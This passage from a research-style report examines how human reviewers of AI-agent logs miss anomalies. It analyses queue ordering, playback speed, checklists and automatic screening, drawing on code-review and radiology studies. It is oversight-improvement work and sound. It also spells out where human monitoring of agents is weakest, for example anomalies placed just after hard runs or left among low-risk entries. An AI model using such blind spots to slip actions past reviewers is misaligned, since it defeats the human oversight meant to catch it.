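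| Order | Easy runs directly after a hard one | Hard runs directly after a hard one |
|---|---|---|
| All hard runs first | 1 | 7 |
| All hard runs last | 0 | 7 |
| An easy run after each hard one | 8 | 0 |
| Random (average) | 6.4 | 1.4 |

Suppose that 20% of hard runs and 2% of easy runs contain an anomaly, an average of 2.24 anomalies per queue. Suppose also that reviewers are 10 percentage points more likely to miss an anomaly directly after a hard run. Grouping the hard runs at the start or end of the queue then causes about 0.14 extra misses per queue. Following each hard run with an easy one causes about 0.02, so reviewers catch about one more anomaly in every eight queues than with grouping. Random order causes about 0.04, which gives most of the same benefit, and nobody has to decide in advance which runs are easy.

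Nobody has measured the 10 points, and the effect could go the other way, as it seemed to in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Alternating hard and easy runs also changes the workload more often, and Cox-Fuenzalida found that both increases and decreases in workload can make people miss more.

For this rule, an easy run has to be unlikely to contain an anomaly. A run whose anomaly is easy to recognise is a poor choice, because the leaked password file was also easy to recognise. If the tool uses a classifier to pick the easy runs, any anomaly the classifier overlooks will tend to appear just after a hard run, where reviewers may be least likely to notice it.

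### Riskiest first

Putting the riskiest runs first helps if reviewers run out of time or stop paying attention. Suppose a reviewer has time for only 20 of the 40 runs in the example. In random order, those 20 contain an average of 1.12 anomalies. If the eight hard runs, which are also the riskier ones, come first, the average rises to 1.84. That gain of 0.72 is nearly six times the number of missed anomalies that a reviewer of the whole queue would avoid by alternating hard and easy runs instead of grouping the hard ones. A tool could combine the two rules by choosing the 20 runs by risk and then spreading out the hard ones.

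The best evidence that early items get more attention comes from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes before adding them to a project. The files in a change resemble runs in a queue, because a reviewer can read them in any order. Most review tools list the files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) found that in 138 open-source Java projects, files lower in the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of the changes and whether the file was a test.

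Fregnan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change of five short files with one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last. For about half of the participants, the researchers swapped the two files. One bug was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation, and the other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program carry on into the wrong instructions. These are the percentages of participants who found each bug:

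| | In the first file | In the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | 61 | 36 |
| Missing "break" | 52 | 43 |

Only the difference for the missing case was statistically reliable (p = 0.011). Participants also had the first file on screen for longer than the last, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. Most participants did not think a file's position had affected whether they found the bugs.

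The experiment also gives some evidence on whether finding one anomaly makes people miss another. Of the participants who found the bug in the first file, 43% also found the one in the last file, compared with 35% of those who missed the first. Fregnan and colleagues found no sign that finding one bug affected whether participants found the other. But careful reviewers are more likely to find both bugs, which could hide a small harmful effect of finding the first.

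A much larger study found only a slight relationship between position and missed bugs. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 756,814 files from 330,343 code changes. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it included a bug fix. By that measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position, and the correlation between position and missed bugs was 0.02.

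Even that small difference may not be due to a file's position. A file can be thirtieth only in a change with at least 30 files, and large changes may differ from small ones in other ways. The measure is also crude, because a later bug fix may fix a problem that didn't exist when reviewers saw the file. Reviewers also don't always follow the order on the screen. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.6% departed from alphabetical order, often starting with the largest changes.

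Reading something first may help reviewers find problems there at the expense of problems elsewhere. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) studied reviewers who read the tests before the code being tested. These reviewers found more defects in the tests and as many in the main code, but fewer maintainability problems in the main code. In another experiment, Baum and colleagues found no substantial evidence that the order of the parts of a change affects how well people review it.

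The main drawback of putting the riskiest runs first is that reviewers may miss anomalies in the rest of the queue. In the example, only 2% of the remaining runs contain an anomaly, and reviewers who know how the tool sorts the queue have good reason to expect nothing there. The anomalies that remain also received low risk scores. Mixing some randomly chosen low-scoring runs in near the top would make reviewers more likely to catch these anomalies and would let the organisation estimate how many anomalies receive low scores.

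### Hardest first or hardest last

Reviewers who start with the hardest runs have the most time and energy for them. Leaving those runs until last lets reviewers get used to the material first and ensures that no easy run follows a hard one. But a reviewer who doesn't finish in time won't reach the runs that most need a person's judgement.

The closest thing to a test of the second rule is a study of mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, had 13 radiologists read 150 women's mammograms in three orders. One was random, another went from the least dense breasts to the densest, and for the third, a machine-learning program grouped mammograms that looked alike.

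Cancers are harder to see in dense breasts. In a Dutch study of 111,898 examinations, *Volumetric breast density affects performance of digital screening mammography*, screening detected 85.7% of cancers in the least dense category and 61.0% in the densest. Rising density is therefore roughly an order from easy to hard:

| | Random | Rising density | Similar appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 81% | 81% | 80% |
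| Healthy women correctly cleared | 86% | 89% | 84% |
| Seconds per examination | 27.9 | 24.3 | 28.4 |

When radiologists read mammograms in order of increasing breast density, they read faster and were slightly better overall at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Their score on a standard measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.92 to 0.93 (p = 0.009). They detected almost exactly as many cancers, so any improvement was in avoiding false alarms, but Gommers and colleagues didn't treat the difference in false alarms alone as reliable.

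These results are weak support for leaving hard logs until last. The researchers chose the order because eyes adapt to similar backgrounds, which may make anything unusual stand out. Reading text doesn't involve that kind of adaptation. The researchers also didn't test an order from dense to less dense, so we can't tell whether radiologists benefited from starting with the easy cases or from seeing cases of similar density together. Half of the women in the study had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

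### Similar runs together

Grouping similar runs can save reviewers from working out the same thing repeatedly. Suppose it takes two minutes to find out which databases an agent may change, and a reviewer needs to know this for six runs. A reviewer who reads those runs one after another may have to find out only once, which saves ten minutes. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66% of developers wanted review tools to group files that depend on each other or let them choose the order.

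In the mammogram study, grouping images by appearance made radiologists slightly slower and did not improve their accuracy. But mammograms that look alike can require different judgements, so the study is only weak evidence about grouping runs by the judgement they require.

The risk of grouping is that reviewers may start looking for more of the same and overlook other kinds of anomaly. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this by showing some reviewers a comment about a bug that an earlier reviewer had supposedly found. The 85 participants, mostly programmers, each reviewed one of two code changes. Each change contained a second bug of the kind in the comment and one of a different kind. These are the percentages of participants who found them:

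| | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a kind of bug that reviewers rarely check for | | |
| Another bug of that kind | 62 | 12 |
| Bug of a different kind | 67 | 82 |
| Comment on a kind of bug that reviewers often check for | | |
| Another bug of that kind | 45 | 32 |
| Bug of a different kind | 59 | 64 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically reliable. The comment evidently reminded people to check for something they would otherwise have ignored. The researchers conclude that existing comments work as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs.

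The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is weak. With the two changes combined, 63% of people who saw a comment found the bug of a different kind, compared with 71% of those who didn't. A rough calculation shows that these numbers are compatible with anything from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 11. The participants also read about the first bug instead of finding it themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a difficult discovery.

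For log review, the first row is the more useful result. If reviewers rarely check for a certain kind of anomaly, showing them a clear example early may help them find others. The example doesn't have to come from the same queue.

### A different order for each reviewer

If two people review every queue, the tool can give them different orders, so that a run that follows a hard one for the first reviewer follows something else for the second. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of anomalies normally and 30% directly after a hard run, and that their misses are independent. A queue contains two anomalies, one of which comes directly after a hard run in the usual order. These are the chances that both reviewers miss each anomaly:

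| | First anomaly | Second anomaly | Missed per 100 queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, with the first anomaly after the hard run | 30% × 30% = 9% | 20% × 20% = 4% | 13 |
| Each anomaly after the hard run for one reviewer only | 30% × 20% = 6% | 20% × 30% = 6% | 12 |

Varying the order lowers the chance that both reviewers miss the first anomaly but raises the chance that both miss the second, so it spreads the risk more than it reduces it. Having a second reviewer makes a much bigger difference, since one reviewer alone would miss 50 anomalies in 100 such queues.

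In general, if the two miss rates are a and b, the total is a² + b² with the same order and 2ab with different orders. The difference is (a − b)², the square of the carry-over effect. Using different orders would therefore prevent one missed anomaly per 100 queues if the effect is 10 percentage points, and nine if it is 30.

Reviewers' misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because some anomalies are hard for everyone. In the extreme case, both reviewers miss the hardest 20% of anomalies normally and the hardest 30% after a hard run. If they see the items in the same order, both miss 50 anomalies per 100 queues. With different orders, both miss 40, because one reviewer always reads each anomaly under normal conditions. Varying the order therefore helps more when misses are shared, even though a second reviewer is less useful overall.

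In England's breast screening programme, two specialists read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to call her back for further tests. A very large trial in the programme, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), tested whether the two readers would find more cancers if they read each batch in opposite orders. The researchers expected readers to become less vigilant as a batch went on, so with opposite orders the two would be most vigilant for different women.

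The trial, known as CO-OPS, included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. For each of 37,688 batches, typically of about 35 women, software randomly chose whether the two readers worked in the same order or in opposite orders. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. They also disagreed about equally often in the two groups. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the results were much the same at the 16 centres that prevented this.

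Reading batches in opposite orders had little to correct, because the expected decline in detection didn't happen. Individual readers were as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth woman of a batch as in the first, while the share of women they wanted to call back fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

The trial doesn't show whether a hard case affects the next one. Reversing a batch changes which case follows a hard one, but the benefit would have been far too small to detect. Suppose one case in ten is hard and the miss rates match those in the example. Of every 1,000 cancers, about 100 would come directly after a hard case and another 100 directly before one. Opposite orders would then catch one more cancer per 1,000 if the readers' misses were independent, or ten more in the extreme case. Each half of the trial found roughly 5,200 cancers, so the gain would be between five and about 50. The researchers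 designed the trial to detect an increase of about 300.

Later work on the same data suggests that position matters little even in much longer sessions. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed readers through up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a woman's screening, to include those that readers might have missed. Readers detected as large a share of cancers late in a session as early on. Over the session, their time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they called back fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. After a break, they slowed down and called back more women again, but didn't detect more cancers.

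*Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, a Norwegian study of about three million readings, used a statistical model to estimate that radiologists detected 88.7% of cancers at position 10 in a batch and 87.7% at position 60. The number of cancers they correctly identified fell much more, from 7.2 per 1,000 readings in the first three positions to 3.8 after position 66, probably because later positions contained fewer cancers. If radiologists had been overlooking the rest, their misses should have increased, but these fell slightly.

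This comparison shows why a random order is useful. When the order of cases reflects their difficulty or risk, an organisation can't easily tell whether reviewers are getting worse or the cases are changing. If it shuffled even part of its queue, it could check whether its reviewers miss more anomalies late in a session or just after a run of difficult cases.

Breast screening and code review may differ because screening readers have to record a decision about every woman, while code reviewers can skim the last file and stop. If so, a tool that requires a verdict on every run might keep reviewers from skimming the runs at the end of the queue. But permission prompts also require a decision each time, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command anyway. Screening readers are also trained specialists whose results the programme audits, which may matter more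 than the required decision.

### Spacing targets in rapid image triage

Order matters most for the attentional blink when items appear as fast as they do in blink experiments. In rapid image triage, an analyst looks for targets as small pieces of a large picture, such as a satellite image, flash by at around ten a second. Keeping targets more than half a second apart should prevent most blinks, but nobody knows in advance which pieces contain a target.

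One solution is to show the pieces twice, in different random orders. Suppose there are 50 pieces, each shown for a tenth of a second, and two of them contain a target. The chance that a particular target comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the other is about 7.6%, and the chance that it does so in both showings is about 0.6%.

Showing the pieces once at half the speed takes the same ten seconds. A given target then falls in the blink window about 4% of the time, but the analyst gets a longer look at every piece. This arithmetic is based only on the usual timing of the blink, so we can't tell from it which method would lead analysts to miss fewer targets.

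Shuffling could work for unrelated images, such as screenshots of the final results of many runs, but the actions in a sped-up recording of a single run have to stay in sequence. The only way to space them out is to play the recording more slowly.

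## How to display the log

Even when entries have to stay in order, a review tool can control how quickly they appear and what happens after the reviewer finds an anomaly. Nobody appears to have tested whether such changes help people catch a second anomaly in an agent's log, so most of the evidence comes from studies that used X-rays, video and letters on a screen.

### Slower playback and pauses

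A blink requires two events within about half a second. A tool that has the action log as well as the recording could keep actions further apart than that by skipping the waits between them and holding each action on the screen for a second. A 30-minute run with 300 actions would then take five minutes to review. Without the log, a tool could limit the playback speed instead. For an agent that never acts more than once every two seconds, the limit would be four times normal speed. But agents also act in bursts, and a limit slow enough for the bursts would waste time on the waits between them.

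People start to miss things at modest playback speeds even without an attentional blink. In a dolphin study, *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of High Definition Cameras*, four trained observers watched the same six videos at normal speed and at 1.75, 2 and 4 times that speed. They missed groups of dolphins only at speeds above 1.75 times normal.

Doctors face a similar choice in capsule endoscopy, where a patient swallows a tiny camera that takes up to 50,000 pictures of the small intestine. *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* cites a European limit of ten pictures a second for pictures shown one at a time, and cites a small loss in detection at faster speeds. But a speed limit doesn't guarantee good detection. Becker's ASC describes a study in which 17 physicians found between 26% and 47% of abnormalities, depending on how they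 viewed the pictures.

An automatic pause at a flagged event would give the reviewer time to deal with it before the next one. Raymond and colleagues found that a brief pause after the first target prevents the blink, which supports this idea. But a tool can pause only at events it flags, and it might not flag the database command in the opening example. So reviewers also need a quick way to pause the recording themselves, and it should jump back slightly when it resumes. If someone takes 0.7 seconds to press the key at eight times speed, 5.6 seconds of the agent's work will have gone by.

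The equivalent on a live console is paging, in which the console holds new lines until the reviewer asks for them. But the reviewer falls behind. If an agent prints five ten-word lines a second and the reviewer takes 2.5 seconds to read each one, about 276 unread lines pile up every minute. Paging therefore works better for finished runs, or for agents that stop before risky actions, than for live supervision.

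Entries in a finished log stay visible, which protects reviewers who read them or look again. This does less for reviewers who skim, because Adamo and colleagues found a dip like the attentional blink even in displays that stayed on the screen.

### Hiding or marking a found anomaly

Subsequent search misses happen while everything is still visible, so they need other remedies. One is to change how the first target looks after the person has found it. *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search* (Cain and Mitroff, 2013) found that people searched more accurately when the found target disappeared or turned a distinctive colour. Replacing it with an ordinary distractor did not help.

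Cain and Mitroff concluded that remembering the found target harms the search for a second one more than the found target's conspicuous appearance does. Memory experiments by Gorbunova and colleagues cast doubt on this, but removing or colouring the found target could still help for another reason.

Colouring a reported log entry is safer than removing it, because a reviewer may need it to understand a later one. A tool could fold the entry into one coloured line with the verdict beside it, and let the reviewer reopen it. This might do little for a reviewer who is still puzzling over the entry, because they will remember it whether or not it is on the screen.

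### Showing the same log again

When an airport screener notices a suspicious item, staff can remove it and X-ray the bag again. Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014), in *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, tested whether a similar procedure prevents subsequent search misses. People looked for dark and faint Ts among similar shapes. As soon as they clicked on a T, the search ended, and the display came back later without that T.

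In the first experiment, it came back after a blank screen lasting half a second. In six others, it came back three to five displays later. These are the percentages of faint Ts that people found:

| | Faint T alone | Faint T after the dark one |
|---|---|---|
| Back after half a second (12 people from a university) | 59.6 | 50.4 |
| Back three to five displays later (58 people from the university) | 61.2 | 61.4 |
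| Back three to five displays later (29 airport security officers) | 60.5 | 63.4 |

The delayed version worked even when the researchers told people that displays would return and marked the returning ones with a coloured border. Cain and colleagues conclude that the delay eliminated subsequent search misses.

That conclusion depends on how they measured the misses. They counted only displays in which people found the dark T first, and that selection exaggerates the effect. Across all the experiments, people found the dark T first in about 81% of two-target displays and the faint one first in about 18%. If those shares also apply to the first experiment, people found the faint T in about 59% of its two-target displays, almost exactly as often as when it was alone. The dark T may therefore not have caused any extra misses for the delay to prevent.

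The same calculation for the 58 people in the delayed version gives about 68%, compared with 61% when the faint T was alone. So the delay seems to help, perhaps because people search the whole display again instead of continuing from where they stopped.

A fresh search is useful because many misses happen by chance. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) reports that when people searched the same displays twice, their misses of clearly visible targets were essentially random. A reviewer who reads the log a second time should therefore catch most of the obvious anomalies they missed the first time, but fewer of the hard ones.

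For logs, the remedy would mean showing the reviewer a run again, after three to five others, if they found an anomaly in it. The 40-run queue in the earlier example contains about 2.24 anomalies. If each is in a different run, and each run takes five minutes to reread, the repetition adds about 11 minutes to a 200-minute queue, or 6%. The reviewer should still report the first anomaly immediately, in case someone can limit the damage.

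Cain and colleagues acknowledge that their displays were hard to remember and that real scenes may be easier to remember. A reviewer who recognises a run might skim it the second time. Giving the second reading to someone else would avoid this.

### Prompts and checklists

A tool could also ask the reviewer to check the rest of the run after each report. No study appears to have tested such a prompt. The forest experiment gives some reason to expect it to help, because people who searched longer after finding an obvious face found more of the faint ones.

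Enforcing a minimum search time is less promising. Cain and colleagues made people wait three seconds before they could answer that a display had no T, to stop them from pressing the key out of habit. But Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* that people may stop searching long before they answer. Requiring the reviewer to open every remaining log entry would make more sense, although they could still open them without reading them.

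People may also come to dismiss any prompt without thinking, as many do with approval prompts. In the example queue, a prompt after every run would appear 40 times, while one shown only after a reported anomaly would appear about twice.

Radiologists have tested more structured ways of searching. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) had 20 people read 58 chest X-rays twice, once with an artificial nodule added. The readers described aloud what they were looking at. The nodule interfered less than expected with their detection of other abnormalities, perhaps because talking made them search more systematically.

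The researchers suspected that the readers had in effect made up their own checklists, so Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave 20 readers a formal one in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* The nodule again had no detectable effect on other abnormalities, but overall accuracy was much lower: 0.68 with the checklist, compared with 0.75 in the earlier study, where readers described their search (on the same scale as in the mammogram study). A checklist that lowers accuracy both with and without a nodule can hide the nodule's effect without preventing misses.

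Those readers had to look away from the X-ray to use the list. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, tested a spoken checklist with 20 radiologists and 64 X-rays. The added nodule still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities. Adamo and colleagues write in their 2021 review that checklists "did affect" subsequent search misses, but the context and these two studies suggest they left out the word "not".

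Checklists have done better at helping people find errors in general. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 20 of 40 medical students a checklist for reading chest X-rays. On images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and the others found 41.9%. The checklist made no difference on images with one abnormality, and students found it time-consuming.

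*Development and validation of a checklist* describes a task closer to log review, in which people looked for errors in automatically generated radiotherapy plans. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one. They always worked without it first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also split 14 trainees into two groups. The group with the checklist found 70% of errors and the group without it found 53%, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

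Reviewers could use a checklist to check whether any password left the system or whether the agent changed anything outside its permissions. This might remind them to look for a different kind of anomaly after finding the first. But the radiology results give little reason to expect a checklist to prevent subsequent search misses, and completing it takes time on every run.

### Marks on the log

Highlighting suspicious entries may not help reviewers notice a second anomaly, given the results of similar aids in radiology. Adamo and colleagues' review reports that computer-generated marks on suspicious areas did not reduce subsequent search misses in a 2007 study. It also reports that injected dyes that make some abnormalities stand out increased these misses, possibly because they drew attention away from the rest of the image. A reviewer might likewise neglect the entries that a tool hasn't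 highlighted. For AI agents, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that helped people find errors faster but not more accurately.

Marking every item can work better. Li and colleagues had 20 students look for a T among Ls on a noisy background. Each display appeared twice, once with a yellow box around every letter. The boxes reduced misses, but only for the faintest Ts. Eye tracking suggested that the boxes helped mainly by getting students to look at places they would otherwise have skipped.

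The boxes did not reliably slow people down in this experiment, but they did in an earlier online version. In that earlier work, the researchers also tried highlighting random positions and moving a window across the display in a spiral, and neither helped. None of these displays contained more than one T, so the experiments didn't test second-target misses.

In a log, the equivalent would be to give every action its own separate box. This might help most where a short command sits between hundreds of lines of program output. It wouldn't help a reviewer who looks at a command but doesn't see why it is dangerous.

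### Showing one piece at a time

Diaz and colleagues found that a rapid stream can improve search, although it can also cause an attentional blink. They cut scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books into 16 pieces each and showed the pieces one after another in the middle of the screen, for 150 milliseconds each. For comparison, people saw the whole scene for the same total of 2.4 seconds. Waldo was in half the scenes.

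The 44 students in the analysis found Waldo 50% of the time in the whole scene and 65% in the stream. False alarms also rose, from 10% to 17%, but sensitivity (d′) improved from 1.05 to 1.40. In a later experiment with 49 students, extra false alarms cancelled out much of the gain in hits.

To find out why the stream helped, Diaz and colleagues had another group search in four ways. These are the results for 38 students:

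| | Found Waldo | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 52% | 9% | 1.24 |
| Pieces in the middle of the screen | 70% | 14% | 1.68 |
| Pieces in their original positions | 48% | 25% | 0.72 |
| The same, with time to look at the next position | 70% | 20% | 1.49 |

People see little while their eyes are moving, so eye movements use up search time. A stream shown in one place makes most of them unnecessary. When the pieces appeared across the screen, people had to follow them with their eyes and did badly, unless they had time to move their eyes first. The version with that extra time took nearly nine seconds in total, though, so people may also have benefited from having longer to think.

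The stream never contained more than one Waldo, so spotting one couldn't make people miss another. They also knew exactly what they were looking for and could recognise it at a glance. Log entries take much longer to read, so flashing them on the screen would make review worse.

But the stream also prevented people from skipping parts of the scene or stopping early. A tool could do something similar by showing one log entry at a time and letting the reviewer decide when to continue. It would need to keep earlier entries available for context. Reviewers might also get used to pressing "next" without reading, since they would have to press it about 40 times in a 40-entry run.

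### Settling hard entries and taking breaks

If an unresolved question makes reviewers miss later anomalies, they should settle it before they read on. A tool could ask for a verdict on any entry a reviewer marks as suspicious. But a reviewer who has to choose between "report" and "dismiss" may guess just to move on, so the tool could also let them pass the entry to a colleague with a short note on what is still unclear.

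No one seems to have tested this in log review. The evidence comes from Leroy's work on unfinished tasks and Leroy and Glomb's work on brief plans for returning to them. Handing an entry to a colleague also has drawbacks. The colleague may have to repeat two minutes of work, and someone who receives everyone's hard entries gets a queue with no easy ones.

A hard entry also interrupts the search for other anomalies. *Interruption in visual search*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people looked for particular messages in a simulated inbox and sometimes had to stop to memorise and recall numbers. Difficult interruptions made their search less accurate and made them slower to return to it. This is some of the most direct evidence that a demanding interruption can harm a self-paced search, although memorising numbers is quite different from judging a command. The finding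 is a reason to let reviewers hand over an entry quickly, without filling in a long form.

Breaks can interrupt a search too. In *A global and local perspective of interruption frequency*, people found fewer targets after an interruption and more often said there was no target. They also seemed to restart the search more or less from the beginning. Breaks should therefore come between runs.

Breaks might help because tired people miss more. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* found that fatigue reduces correct detections more than false alarms. But breaks did not help readers detect more cancers in the English breast screening data. Short breaks take little time, but there is not much evidence that they would keep reviewers from missing a second anomaly after a difficult first one.

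### Automatic screening

Software can also decide which entries a person sees. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment, and a second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Without the automatic reviewer, Codex would have asked the user 720 times.

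The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of a set of artificial overeager actions. At that rate, screening 1,000 entries with 20 anomalies would miss about two of them, so the share of anomalies among the remaining entries would fall from 2% to 0.2%. A person checking those entries would be looking for anomalies that are rarer and probably harder to recognise. A person who sees only the cases that the software can't settle would instead have a short queue made up almost entirely of hard decisions.

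One way to counter the effects of rarity is to plant known anomalies and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this practice helped people find more rare targets and made them search for longer. The planted anomalies would also show how many reviewers miss, but checking them would take reviewers' time.

Software that selects only the highlights of a recording saves more time but can leave out important findings. With *New Generation Express View*, a tool for shortening capsule endoscopy videos, median reading time fell from 71 minutes to 13, but doctors initially identified only 86% of the patients whose abnormalities showed up in a standard reading. In *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool*, doctors who saw only 100 automatically chosen pictures made a diagnosis in 27.5% of examinations, compared with 36.0%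 for standard reading.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower playback | Blink | Timing of the blink; more misses in fast video | Longer review |
| Pause at a suspicious event | Blink, or thinking while the recording runs | A pause prevents the blink in letter streams | Only works if the tool or reviewer notices the event |
| Paging instead of scrolling | Blink, or lines that disappear unread | No direct test | Reviewer falls behind a live agent |
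| Entries that stay visible | Blink | Reviewers can look again, but a similar dip occurs when people skim | Little |
| Removing or colouring a found anomaly | Subsequent search misses | Better search in Cain and Mitroff's experiments | Removal hides context |
| Showing the run again later | Subsequent search misses and chance misses | Second targets found as often as single ones in Cain and colleagues' experiments | About 6% more reading in the example |
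| Prompt or minimum search | Stopping early | No direct test of either | Habitual dismissal; waiting without searching |
| Checklist | Stopping early, or looking for more of the same | Failed to prevent subsequent search misses; may help find errors in general | Time on every run |
| Marks on suspicious entries | Overlooked anomalies | No reduction in subsequent search misses in a 2007 X-ray study | Neglect of unmarked entries |
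| Boxes around every entry | Skipped entries | Fewer misses of faint letters in Li and colleagues' experiment | Possibly slower reading |
| One entry at a time | Skipped entries | Better search for single targets in Diaz and colleagues' picture streams | Less context; habitual clicking |
| Verdict, note or hand-off | Carry-over from an open question | Indirect, from studies of unfinished tasks | Hasty verdicts; a colleague's time |
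| Breaks between runs | Fatigue | Mixed | A few minutes |
| Automatic screening | Too many entries | Far fewer requests for approval | Remaining anomalies are rarer or harder |
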